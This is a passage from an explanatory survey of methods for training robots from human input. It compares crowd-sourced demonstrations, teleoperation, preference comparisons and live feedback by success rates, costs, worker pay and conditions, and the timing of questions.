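A project with spare robot time could instead ask the expert for more demonstrations. Song and colleagues compared this with using the crowd, for a more common type of policy that predicts a short stretch of movement rather than the next goal pose. They turned each crowd answer into a straight-line movement at the expert's average speed. They trained every policy on the same set of teleoperated recordings, plus either more of these or new CrowdMAPS recordings.

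| Task | Recordings: starting set / extra expert / CrowdMAPS | Starting set only | With extra expert recordings | With CrowdMAPS, K = 1 | With CrowdMAPS, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 10 / 5 / 5 | 36% | 56% | 36% | 76% |
| Insertion | 200 / 100 / 60 | 0% | 24% | 16% | 40% |
| Pouring | 50 / 50 / 45 | 48% | 80% | 76% | 92% |
| Sorting | 50 / 50 / 50 | 16% | 52% | 32% | 88% |
| Switches (share of lights turned on) | 80 / 80 / 80 | 29% | 54% | 41% | 70% |

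CrowdMAPS with K = 10 did better than the extra expert recordings on every task. Across the first four tasks, the robot succeeded in 74 of 100 trials with CrowdMAPS and 53 with the expert recordings. The difference was clearest in Sorting (22 successes out of 25 against 13), while the difference in Pouring (23 against 20) could be luck. With K = 1, CrowdMAPS did worse than the expert recordings on every task, so the advantage comes from the added answers.

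CrowdMAPS used 2.2 hours of robot time and the expert recordings used 2.3. But to reach the same performance, CrowdMAPS took about 1.5 times as much human time in total. It therefore makes most sense when robots are scarcer than people.

### Checking answers that no robot has tried

Checking the crowd's answers is a large part of the work. The researcher accepted 98% of answers for Insertion, 94% for Switches, 83% for Sorting, 66% for Pouring and 51% for Drawer. To get nine extra answers for each open step in five Drawer recordings, with 11 open steps per recording, a project needs 495 accepted answers. At a 51% acceptance rate, someone would have to check about 970 answers.

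The researcher also rejected answers that departed from the expert's strategy, even if they might have worked. Suppose the expert always grips a cup from the side and a trainer suggests gripping it from above. That grip may work, but no recording shows what to do next, so the policy may be unable to pour from there. Song and colleagues call this problem "MAPS shift". Rejecting such answers and giving the rest less weight reduces the risk, but it also discards some of the variety that a crowd could offer.

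Other annotation projects check only some of the answers. For *Event2Reward* (2026), ten people marked events in 8,146 recordings of real robots, and an AI model annotated the same recordings separately. Reviewers examined all 1,370 recordings referred to them, plus a sample of 800 from the 6,776 where the two versions agreed. Of those 800, 26 needed changes. If the sample was typical, about 220 of the 6,776 had annotation mistakes. That may be acceptable if the alternative is to review everything. The method would need changes for CrowdMAPS because two people can choose different gripper positions and both be right.

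CrowdMAPS also takes work to set up, because somebody has to supply 3D models and written descriptions of the objects for each task. The tests involved one arm moving objects on a table without fast motion. Folding cloth or coordinating two arms would probably require a different interface, because a single gripper position doesn't give enough information about how to do the task.

### Repairing or drawing a movement

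The idea of having a crowd build on one person's demonstration goes back at least to 2014. In *Accelerating imitation learning through crowdsourcing*, Chung, Forbes and colleagues (2014) proposed adding crowd examples when a robot has too few from the people it meets. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes*, Forbes, Chung and colleagues (2014) asked 31 people to repair demonstrations that no longer worked because the objects had moved. For instance, if a plate was farther away, some recorded gripper positions might be out of reach, and the person dragged them to better places in a 3D view.

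The participants made 465 repairs in a laboratory. Each spent about 15 minutes on instructions and another 48 making 15 repairs, or just over three minutes per repair. Forbes and colleagues thought this might be too long for a large crowd. In CrowdMAPS, people give one gripper position at a time, which helps explain why each answer takes only about ten seconds.

The software could check whether the arm could reach a position, but not whether the gripper would hold the object at that position. The robot therefore had to choose among repairs of unknown quality for each new arrangement of objects. When it used the repair whose maker reported the most confidence, it succeeded in seven out of ten tests on each of the two harder tasks. But people often reported 100% confidence, including for repairs that failed.

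Drawing also lets people demonstrate a task without controlling the robot. In *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025), a person draws the gripper's path on a picture of the scene and marks where it should turn, open or close. Software then moves the objects in the picture, so the next drawing covers a new situation without anyone rearranging the real objects.

Twelve people who had never used the system each gave four drawings and one physical demonstration per task. The resulting policies did about as well as policies trained on five teleoperated demonstrations per person, and the participants spent significantly less time. But each task had only ten test trials, so a moderate difference in success could have gone unnoticed. A flat drawing leaves out depth and how objects respond to touch. In a separate test with experts, policies trained on drawings alone did significantly worse than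 policies trained on drawings and ten physical demonstrations.

### Trying out the alternatives

The robot can also try the variations itself. In *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (Oh, Murooka and colleagues, 2025), a person gives one demonstration and then marks spheres around key points on the path to show how far the gripper can stray without hitting anything. The robot records itself moving from the path to random points on each sphere, and the software reverses the recordings to show how to get back. The policy can then learn to recover from small errors, which it can't learn from CrowdMAPS answers.

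On two real tasks, this method took about a minute of human time, compared with 11.5 minutes for 30 ordinary demonstrations. Success was also higher, at 80% against 67% for placing a bottle and 93% against 60% for closing a lid. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage may come from having only one demonstrator's path to learn. A person marks the spheres with a keyboard and a 3D view, so a remote trainer could probably do it, but this hasn't been tested. The robot still has to perform every variation, and the method doesn't cover variations that involve contact.

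A world model, which predicts what would happen after each action, can take the robot's place. In *Hi-WM* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the policy acts inside such a model, and a person takes over briefly when it is about to fail. The system saves the moment before the failure, so the person can return to it and correct the policy in several ways. On three real tasks, this raised average success by 37.9 points over the original policy. Trainers can see the consequences of an action without using a robot, provided the model predicts them accurately.

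### Judging recordings

Remote trainers can also judge a recording without changing its actions. It can be hard to say which of two recordings is better when one robot is faster and the other more careful. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people name their own criteria, such as speed or safety, and compare two recordings on each one. A single reward model takes the criterion's name as input along with the recording, so it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean nearly the same thing.

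Across six tasks, four of them on real robots, this method improved success by 38 points over methods that used only success labels or overall comparisons. It also scores separately the standards that an overall vote would combine, which could be especially useful with a crowd. The policy learns which behaviour matches each combination of scores, so users can later ask for more speed or more care without retraining it.

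People's judgements can remain useful long after they are collected. In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues trained a reward model on people's judgements of a new task, then used it to score all their earlier recordings, including those made for other tasks. The robot could then learn the new task from old data. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) applies a similar idea to actions. Once human corrections have improved a policy, that policy supplies new actions for the states in older recordings.

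Software can also choose which parts of a recording to keep. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model separates useful progress and recoveries from idle time and the moves that lead to failure. With the same amount of human correction, adding the useful parts made the gains in success 1.5 to 3 times as large. The corrections came from a trained operator who, with one colleague on the floor, supervised twelve robots.

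## When does guidance cost less than demonstration?

Guidance costs less than demonstration when a robot can practise cheaply without anyone watching, or when people can judge a task but can't perform it. For most other tasks, demonstrations are probably better value. A phone demonstration in a simulator costs about as much as two comparisons but contains far more information.

### What a project pays for

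Five costs add up to the price of training an agent:

total cost = (trainer hours × hourly pay) + (robot hours × cost per robot hour) + equipment + setup + checking

The cost per robot hour covers the purchase price, wear and repairs. Agarwal and colleagues list a price of about $20,000 for ALOHA, a rig in which two robot arms copy two smaller ones that the operator moves by hand. If the rig lasts 2,000 hours, or about one working year, the purchase price comes to $10 an hour. The MATRIX-3, a humanoid robot, sells for around $99,000, according to Fortune (2026), or about $50 an hour over the same period. Estimates vary widely, as the title of Minevich's *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (2026) suggests. Repairs also take skilled labour. In Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain*, a senior roboticist expected to spend at least ten hours repairing a broken humanoid, and the laboratory paused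 its physical experiments in the meantime.

Equipment means whatever the trainer holds or wears. A phone costs the project nothing if the trainer already owns one. Agarwal and colleagues give a single price range of $0 to $500 for phones, headsets, 3D mice and keyboards, so $500 is a cautious figure for a headset, though prices change. GELLO, a small copy of a robot arm that the operator moves by hand, costs about $300. Unlike ALOHA's price, this excludes the robot.

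Setup is the expert work done before the first trainer logs in, such as building a simulated scene or installing cameras. Checking includes control questions, which have known answers, and the time spent on unusable recordings.

### Phone demonstrations are mostly wages

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that COBALT's computing costs $1.92 per 1,000 demonstrations. They assume that four operators share a graphics processor that rents for $0.92 an hour, and that each operator produces 120 demonstrations an hour. With one operator per processor, the cost would be $7.67.

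These costs don't include wages. Collecting 1,000 demonstrations at 120 an hour takes 8.3 hours, which costs $125 at a wage of $15 an hour. Wages therefore make up 98% of the total, and sharing the processor saves only about 4%.

The true cost is probably higher, because 120 an hour means one success every 30 seconds without a break or a failed attempt. Counting abandoned attempts, the people in COBALT's device study needed about 42 seconds per success, which raises the wages for 1,000 demonstrations to $175. Longer tasks cost more. Successful kitchen recordings averaged 48 seconds, or 75 an hour, so 1,000 cost $200 before counting failures. COBALT's filter then discards half of all recordings, so a project that needs 1,000 demonstrations after filtering has to pay for 2,000, or about $350 at the 42-second rate.

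With a headset, the wages are nearly the same ($184 per 1,000 demonstrations), but the $500 headset adds more to the cost of each demonstration for a crowd than for an employee. For one employee who records 1,000 demonstrations, it adds 50 cents to each. COBALT's crowd averaged at most 135 demonstrations per person, so if every member needed one, it would add at least $3.70 to a demonstration that costs 18 cents in wages. Phones are therefore the better choice for a crowd, though headsets suit employees who can share them across shifts.

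These low prices apply only in simulation, where somebody first has to build the scene. Agarwal and colleagues expect the supply of varied, high-quality simulated environments to become the next bottleneck. Moving to a real robot also costs more. They recorded 98 expert demonstrations of lifting a cube with a real arm, and the resulting policy succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts.

### Demonstrations on a real robot

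On a real robot, operators work more slowly and usually earn more. In *FOMI* (2026), which tested contact-heavy tasks, teleoperation produced 8.4 demonstrations every ten minutes, or about 50 an hour. Weekday's job advertisement *Robotics Data Collection & Annotation* offers $35 an hour to operate humanoids and robot arms in Santa Clara, California. At those rates, 1,000 demonstrations take about 20 hours and cost $690 in wages, plus $200 for the robot at $10 an hour. Each demonstration therefore costs about 90 cents, five times the price of a phone demonstration in a simulator.

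Companies that sell such recordings charge much more. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* reports that Encord, a San Francisco startup, charges clients up to $1,000 per hour for training data. The operator's wage is a small part of that, and the rest has to cover the robots, a replica of a furnished home, the attempts that operators delete and the company's profit. Potter (*How to Train Your Robot*, 2026) calls expense probably the biggest drawback of teleoperation. Potter's understanding is that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

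### What a comparison costs

Balsells and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 to answer 12 questions, which took about two minutes, or about $15 an hour. Four of the 12 were control questions, so each useful question cost 6.25 cents. In the simulated Four Rooms task, the 66 accepted workers supplied 445 labels, 83 fewer than if each had labeled all eight useful questions. Some of the missing answers were probably "I don't know".

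The cost per label was therefore 7.4 cents if the project paid only the accepted workers, and 8.8 cents if it also paid the 12 it rejected. These are estimates, because Balsells and colleagues don't say whether the rejected workers were paid. Amazon's fees would add to either figure.

At these prices, all 445 labels cost between $33 and $39, enough to pay for about 200 phone demonstrations in a simulator at 17.5 cents each. Questions that are quicker to answer would cost less. The kitchen volunteers needed only about four seconds per pair, so at the same hourly pay and without control questions, each pair would cost less than 2 cents.

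### Costs that guidance moves to the robot

Labels are only a small part of the cost of guidance. The robot has to discover the movements itself, so the project pays for practice instead of paying an operator. The TurtleBot that learned to cross a living room needed eight hours of robot time, about ten demonstrations and a camera system to track its position. The table compares that run with the three kinds of demonstration. It assumes that the TurtleBot's labels cost the same as those in Four Rooms, and that any real robot costs $10 an hour.

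| Cost | Guidance, real TurtleBot | Phone, simulated robot | Headset, simulated robot | Dedicated rig, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | 453 comparisons | 1,000 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
| Trainers' pay | $34–40 | $175 | $184 | $690 |
| Robot or computer time | $80 | $3 | $3 | $200 |
| Trainers' equipment | None | None | $500 per headset | $300 for GELLO; part of the robot's price for ALOHA |
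| Setup | Ten demonstrations, tracking cameras, a web page | A simulated scene, an app, a short training course | A simulated scene, an app, a short training course | Installing the robot and arranging objects |
| Checking | Control questions, already in the pay | Filtering doubles the cost per usable recording | Filtering doubles the cost per usable recording | Operators delete spoiled attempts |

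The totals alone don't show which method is cheaper, because the resulting robots aren't equally good. The guided run costs about $129: $80 for robot time, about $40 for labels and $9 for the ten starting demonstrations. The same money would buy about 143 demonstrations at 90 cents each. If imitation needs fewer than that to do equally well, demonstration is cheaper.

This assumes the robot practises alone. If somebody has to watch it for all eight hours at $35 an hour, the guided run costs $280 more and the break-even point rises to 454 demonstrations. The next table repeats the calculation for cheaper and more expensive robots.

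| Cost per robot hour | Break-even if nobody watches | Break-even if somebody watches |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 86 demonstrations | 464 demonstrations |
| $10 | 143 demonstrations | 454 demonstrations |
| $35 | 239 demonstrations | 439 demonstrations |

The cost of guidance depends more on how much supervision the robot needs than on the robot's price. Guidance looks cheap if the robot can run overnight in an empty room, but expensive if someone has to stand beside it. The GEAR arm fell in between because it needed a nudge about every 30 minutes. The TurtleBot might have been cheaper to train by imitation alone, since 143 demonstrations seems like plenty for a wheeled robot with four actions and an accurate reading of its own position. Balsells and colleagues didn't test this.

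A project can also use more labels to save robot time. When Balsells and colleagues asked for feedback more often, the agent began to succeed after fewer steps but used more labels. At $10 per robot hour, an hour of practice costs as much as 114 to 135 labels, so 100 extra labels are worthwhile if they save an hour of robot time.

Safety is harder to quantify. Balsells and colleagues warn that a real robot learning by trial and error can get into catastrophic situations. An operator can also break things, but at least intends each movement.

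### No direct comparison at equal success

No published study appears to have compared the full costs of guidance and teleoperation in reaching the same success rate on the same task. CrowdMAPS recorded both human and robot time, but its crowd supplemented an expert's demonstrations rather than replacing them.

An earlier user study in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared two ways of training a robot to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Participants trained it once with five demonstrations and once with demonstration followed by 15 comparisons. They rated the robot trained with comparisons as significantly better at the task. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), which also describes the study, reports that many participants struggled to teleoperate the robot. With demonstrations alone, the robot often gave so much weight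 to avoiding the obstacle that it didn't try to reach the goal.

However, participants did not find the second method significantly easier. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so 15 questions meant 11 minutes of waiting. At a wage of $15 an hour, each wait would cost 19 cents, more than twice the price of a GEAR label. HuGE and GEAR avoid this wait because they show people states that the agent has already visited.

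*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) gave each learning method the same number of human inputs. Some methods received six demonstrations, and another received two demonstrations and four comparisons. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but it counts a comparison the same as a demonstration, so the results don't show which method costs less.

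### Which tasks suit which method

Guidance has its clearest advantage when people can't perform the task with the available controls, because they then produce no demonstrations, however much they are paid. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people tried to control a robot with a many-fingered hand. With one of the teleoperation systems, AnyTeleop, they recorded no successful demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard or typing on a keyboard. They struggled to judge their distance from the whiteboard, and the robot's delayed response made it hard to press a key briefly. Any of them could presumably still have given guidance by judging which of two whiteboards was cleaner.

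But that doesn't make guidance a good choice for fine manipulation. The agent still has to find the right movements by exploring, and random movements of a many-fingered hand rarely produce a controlled grip. *DexDirect* used a third method, in which people guided the robot's arm directly. This produced 481 successful demonstrations, compared with 151 in the same amount of time using the phone-based TeleDex and 28 using AnyTeleop. At equal pay, a successful demonstration cost about three times as much with TeleDex and 17 times as much with AnyTeleop. Fine manipulation may be one of the worst jobs for a remote crowd, whether it gives guidance or demonstrations, because the best method requires people to stand beside the robot.

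Demonstration has an advantage when the robot is slow, because guidance can take thousands of attempts. Rest of World describes a household robot in Beijing that took an hour to fold about three pieces of clothing. The simulated kitchen arm made roughly 6,700 attempts while its crowd answered questions. At three attempts an hour, the Beijing robot would need 93 days without a break to make that many. Demonstration also has an advantage when the robot or the objects it handles break easily, because every failed attempt risks damage.

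Guidance is much more attractive in a simulator, where practice costs little and crashes do no damage. It also suits matters of opinion, such as where a robot may park, because one operator's demonstrations show only that operator's preference.

Trainers' preferences also depend on the task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2015 experiment in which people usually preferred to rank a robot's options when it had many possible actions, but to make small corrections when the task was complex.

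A project can also combine the two methods. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot first learns from demonstrations and works out which aspects of the task the trainer neglected. A trainer showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup upright but give little thought to how close it gets to a person. The robot then asks comparison questions about that distance and tells the trainer to focus on it. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few. The trainer needs to demonstrate only once, and the project pays for answers only about what the demonstrations missed.

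### Filming people instead of operating robots

Demonstrations are cheaper to collect without a robot. People strap a camera to their head and film themselves doing chores, and developers use the video to train robots. Most people can already fold a towel, and they don't have to learn to use a controller.

Demonstrating without a robot is also faster. In *RoboPaint* (2026), trained operators took between 2.6 and 5.3 times as long to record the same tasks by teleoperation as with their own hands. The gap was widest for two-handed jobs such as clearing a table and folding clothes. In a small test in *HAND Me the Data* (2025), two people worked over three times as fast with their hands as with a virtual-reality controller.

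Each of these demonstrations is usually worth less to the robot, though the gap can be small. In *TouchBridge* (2026), policies trained on 60 human demonstrations per task succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for policies trained on 60 teleoperated ones. *FOMI* found a larger gap between teleoperation and its own handheld-style collection without a robot:

| Demonstrations per task | Collection time | Success rate |
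|---|---|---|
| 25 teleoperated | 30 minutes | 70.5% |
| 25 without a robot | 14 minutes | 42.0% |
| 50 without a robot | 28 minutes | 59.1% |
| 100 without a robot | 56 minutes | 78.4% |

Teleoperation produced the better policy in about half an hour. Matching it without a robot would take roughly 80 demonstrations and 45 minutes, assuming success rises steadily between 50 and 100 demonstrations. If either kind of work costs $35 an hour, working without a robot saves money only when the robot costs more than about $17 an hour. The case for working without one is much stronger when people filming at home earn far less than trained operators. But *FOMI* uses a special force-feedback interface, and ordinary video doesn't record force.

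Developers may also have to combine video with robot recordings, because video contains no robot commands. In *WLA³* (2026), a policy trained with 5% of the usual robot demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time on one task. Adding human demonstrations raised this to 60% but didn't fully replace the missing robot data. Checking is also expensive. In Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026), an Nvidia director calls human review essential when hands move subtly or something hides an object.

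Companies are nonetheless collecting video on a far larger scale than any teleoperation project. Shao reports that Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial. According to Rest of World, the Chinese retailer JD.com is working with the city of Suqian to produce 10 million hours in two years. One Chinese woman earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming her chores. At that rate, the pay for 10 million hours would be about $30 million. Paying teleoperators $35 an hour for the same number of hours would cost $350 million, not including the robots.

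That $3 would also pay for only 34 to 40 of GEAR's comparisons. Part of the difference comes from where the workers live, and a project could hire people in the same places to compare pictures. Even so, filmed chores may compete with guidance more than teleoperation does, because they too can use remote workers with cheap equipment and no training.

### Pay and working conditions

In the United States, operating a robot pays more than Balsells and colleagues paid for comparisons, but the work is physically harder. The Santa Clara job requires people to stand for several hours wearing equipment and to carry up to 50 pounds. A job advertised on EV Careers pays $26 to $30 an hour to run a humanoid, and applicants must be able to stand for eight hours or more a day. A San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk four-legged robots through the city and required no robotics experience (Compton,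 2026, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs*). In 2024, Tesla advertised up to $48 an hour for people to wear motion-capture suits and headsets (Fortune, 2024). Applicants had to be able to walk for more than seven hours a day.

The work is also repetitive. Fernando Flores, whom the Miami Herald profiled at Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee, deleting any attempt that spills, and says the repetition can cause discomfort. A Shanghai robotics startup employs hundreds of young people who spend their days in headsets and exoskeletons, according to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human 'cyber laborers' to train humanoid robots* (2026).

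Remote control lets companies look for cheaper labour abroad. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robots in Massachusetts with operators in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. Encord plans to open a teleoperation centre in California and says it could later move the work to cheaper places.

Pay for filming varies far more than pay for operating robots. Particle.news' *Hundreds in L.A. Paid to Film Chores for Robot Training* reports a rate of about $80 for two hours of footage in Los Angeles. A woman in Chennai earns 250 rupees, just over $2, for an hour of video, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Both rates are for finished footage, so people earn less per hour of work if they have to prepare or repeat a scene. At a studio in southern India, a 21-year-old engineering graduate films about 90 four-minute clips a day, or six hours of video, often of folding a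 towel. She calls the job "tolerable" but feels as though she is always wearing a camera.

Some people welcome the work. Gao Bo, who earns 20 yuan an hour, films for six hours a day while caring for a teenage son. She told Rest of World that nobody had paid her for cooking and laundry before.

Unlike people who film at home, factory workers may not have much choice about taking part. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) reports that managers near Delhi told tailors that head cameras would show clients the quality of their work and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected another purpose, opened the cameras and found recordings of their hands and conversations. GoodElectronics, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid for such recordings and that many workers didn't know technology companies could buy them.

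## When should a platform ask, and how does it cope with late answers?

A platform should ask often when the agent's time is limited, as it is on a real robot, and less often in a simulator, where the agent can easily make another thousand attempts. Late answers do little harm if the platform stores each answer with its question, because an answer about a picture of a half-open cabinet is still valid an hour later. Delay is a bigger problem in live training, where a person reacts while watching the agent and the system has to work out which action the reaction refers to.

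### Matching a live signal to an action

TAMER, which Knox and Stone developed in the late 2000s, is an early example of live training. The trainer watches the agent and gives a signal of −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive), as *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) explains. The agent learns to predict this signal for each state and action, and picks the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future signals, so the trainer has to judge where an action will lead. Deep TAMER (2018), by Warnell and colleagues, used neural networks for the prediction so that the method could handle more complex inputs.

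People need time to see what happened, judge it and press a key. Deep TAMER therefore credits each signal to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, according to *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024). If an agent acts twice a second and the trainer presses "good" at the ten-second mark, the window runs from 6 to 9.8 seconds and contains eight actions. If the trainer meant only one of them, the other seven are praised by mistake. Over many signals the right action should still stand out, because it appears in praised windows more often than the others, but giving that many signals takes up the trainer's time. A window of 0.2 to 1 second would contain only two actions, but it would miss the intended action whenever the trainer took longer than a second to react.

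### Ten minutes of live training

Zhang and colleagues' system, GUIDE, avoids the window by collecting feedback at every step. The trainer hovers the mouse over a scale to give a value between −1 and 1. The program shifts the whole stream back by a fixed delay of two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two maze games. It then adds the trainer's value to the game's reward and trains the agent on the sum. Meanwhile, a second network learns to imitate the trainer so it can supply feedback after the trainer leaves.

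Adding up praise can bring back a problem from *Sophie's Kitchen*, where an agent could earn more by repeating a praised step than by finishing the cake. The risk is small in GUIDE's maze games because the agent loses 1 point per step and the trainer can give back at most 1. Wandering therefore never earns more than zero, while reaching the target earns 10.

Fifty adults with no training in the task or the algorithm each received $20 for a session in which they gave ten minutes of feedback per game. The network that imitated them then gave feedback for another ten minutes. In the maze games, the agent's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm without a trainer, and the agent matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. Averaged over all 50 people, it also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, the simplest game,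 all the methods did about equally well.

The comparison with Deep TAMER probably makes GUIDE's way of collecting feedback look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues trained their version of Deep TAMER on human feedback alone, whereas GUIDE also used the game's reward. Giving both methods that reward would show how much the mouse scale contributes.

People who did better on tests such as mentally rotating shapes also trained better agents. In the hide-and-seek game, people with quicker reflexes did too, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because their feedback lined up better with the actions they meant to rate. The researchers had chosen the one-second delay by trying the game themselves, so it may not suit slower people. A platform could measure each trainer's reaction time at the start and set the delay to match. GUIDE's participants had already taken such a test, clicking when the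 screen changed colour, but the program used the same delay for everyone.

*Pref-GUIDE* builds on GUIDE by applying preference-based learning to live feedback, which could make the feedback more consistent. A trainer who scores a behaviour 0.4 in the second minute may score it 0.1 in the ninth, after seeing the agent do better. The same trainer could still say which of two moments a few seconds apart was better.

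### Live training at a distance

GUIDE's participants used desktop computers supplied for the experiment, so the results don't show how well live training works over the internet. The experiments ran on *CREW* (2024), a platform for studying people and agents together in real time. Its developers ran 50 human-subject studies within a week, which is fast for laboratory work. Balsells and colleagues ran their Four Rooms experiments, including the one with 66 accepted Mechanical Turk workers, in only four hours, and nobody had to be present at a particular moment.

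A slow connection adds a delay that varies from person to person and from minute to minute, so a fixed shift can't remove it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) describes a platform that can avoid this delay in simulated tasks by running the simulation in the participant's browser. Most earlier platforms run it on a server, so every frame has to make a round trip. If a live-training system also ran the simulation in the browser, it could record which frame was on the screen when the person reacted, leaving only the person's reaction time to correct for. The platform can also measure each participant's connection beforehand and turn away those with long delays.

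This doesn't help with a real robot, which can't run in a browser, and it doesn't keep people at the screen. When McDonald and Gonzalez paid 29 Mechanical Turk workers to play 20 rounds of a cooking game with an agent, they excluded six for being almost entirely inactive or leaving the page for most of a round. A live system loses its feedback when someone stops responding, whereas a queue can give the next question to someone else.

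### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

Live systems also differ in whether the system asks for feedback or the person chooses when to give it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two approaches with 44 people in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a robot fetched and carried for them. They could give a thumbs up or down on whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The question appeared after every third delivery for 21 people, while the other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted.

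| Measure | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Approximate negative answers per person | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Prompting produced more answers without a credible increase in mental workload or in the time each answer took. But the volunteered answers were a much closer match for people's later ratings of how safe they had felt. This may be because people who chose their own moment complained about twice as often, despite giving fewer answers (last row, calculated by multiplying the averages above it). Answers to a prompt that appears after a successful delivery can easily leave out a near-collision half a minute earlier.

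Coroiu and colleagues point out that the timing of the prompt may have encouraged positive answers. The wording may have too, because the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was always technically "sufficient". They didn't train an agent on the answers, so it is unclear which set it would have learned more from. For rare problems, such as a robot coming too close, a platform could ask regularly and also leave a button on the screen for complaints.

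### A queue of questions

In asynchronous training, the agent posts questions and people answer them when they can. With HuGE's kitchen settings (20 questions every 50 attempts, dropped after 30 seconds without an answer), the agent loses at most half a minute per 50 attempts if nobody answers. A crowd that responds may delay it for longer. At four seconds an answer, the 2,678 kitchen answers (about 134 batches) take about three hours. The delay matters little in a simulator, but it is better to keep a real robot moving while people answer, as GEAR does.

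*Themis*, a platform by Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026), shows what a larger system needs. It trains a reward model from comparisons of short clips, in these steps:

1. **Choose the clips.** The program takes clips from the agent's recent attempts. In one setting, it pairs them so that three versions of the reward model disagree as much as possible about which is better.
2. **Render them.** The agent's memory holds numbers rather than pictures. A copy of the simulator jumps to the first state of the clip, repeats the recorded actions and saves the frames. If the simulation involves chance, the program has to set every state separately.
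3. **Upload and serve them.** The clips go straight to cloud storage, and the database keeps only their identification numbers and people's answers. A researcher decides when to release the clips, how many people should see each pair and how many answers one person may give.
4. **Store the answers.** A choice counts as 1 for the preferred clip and 0 for the other. A tie counts as one half each, whereas HuGE skips a pair when somebody taps "I don't know".
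5. **Retrain and relabel.** The reward model trains on the stored answers. The program then uses it to recalculate the reward for every step in the agent's memory, so that old experience matches the new scores.

The second step works only in simulation. A real robot can't return to an earlier moment to take a picture, so it has to save its camera images as it goes.

Serving the questions is cheap. Chouliaras and colleagues used scripts to simulate 1,000 users on an ordinary six-core computer. Responses were slow in the first minute, while the simulated users logged in, but the median response time then stayed below a tenth of a second. Renting a powerful enough server would cost between 15 and 18 cents an hour, about as much as two of GEAR's labels.

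Unlike HuGE, *Themis* resumes training only after every pair has received the number of answers the researcher asked for, so a few neglected pairs can hold up the agent. Its Atari tests, in which a program gave the answers, used batches of 128 pairs. If each pair in such a batch independently had a 1% chance of going unanswered for a day, there would be a 72% chance of that happening to at least one. A project with a real crowd could avoid most of this delay by resuming once, say, 90% of the answers were in.

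### How often to ask

Torne and colleagues used synthetic answers in Four Rooms to test asking questions after every attempt and after every 15, 100 or 500 attempts. As in GEAR, asking more often saved steps but used more labels.

The best interval depends on the price of an attempt. In the following example, the number of attempts, the robot's speed and the simulator's cost are made up. A label costs 7.4 cents, as in GEAR's Four Rooms experiment. Each batch has five questions, and a robot hour costs $10.

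| | Questions every 15 attempts | Questions every 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Labels needed | 333 | 100 |
| Cost of labels | $25 | $7 |
| Total on a real robot (one attempt a minute) | $191 | $341 |
| Total in a simulator (100 attempts a minute, $1 an hour) | $25 | $8 |

The extra labels cost about $17 and save $167 of time on the robot, but 17 cents in the simulator. Torne and colleagues also advise, in general terms, asking for fewer labels in simulation and asking more often on a real robot. The real-robot experiments with GEAR followed this pattern. The TurtleBot received an answer about every 64 seconds on average, and the arm pushing a bowl received one every 18 seconds.

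How quickly people answer also sets a limit. Suppose a platform asks for five answers every 15 attempts, which takes one person about 20 seconds. A simulator that runs 100 attempts a minute finishes 15 in nine seconds, so it would have to wait, or several people would have to answer at once. With a robot that makes one attempt a minute, the same person would be busy for about 20 seconds in every 15 minutes.

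Asking more than five questions per batch may bring little benefit. Torne and colleagues tried batches of 1, 5, 20 and 100 questions in Four Rooms. The agent needed about the same number of steps with 5, 20 or 100, but clearly more with 1. They conclude that answers beyond the fifth are mostly redundant for the goal selector. If this also held in the kitchen, where each batch had 20 questions, about 670 labels might have been enough, instead of 2,678. But Four Rooms is simpler than the kitchen, and its synthetic answers had no added errors. With real people, some of the extra answers help to cancel out mistakes.

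### Which questions to ask

A platform can also save labels by asking only where the right action is still uncertain. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* does this for right/wrong judgements of single actions. After each attempt, the program estimates the probability p that each action the agent took was the best one available. It bases the estimate partly on how much reward the agent has earned after that action, which counts for more the more often the agent has tried it. It also uses how many trainers have called the action right or wrong, adjusted for how reliable each trainer seems to be.

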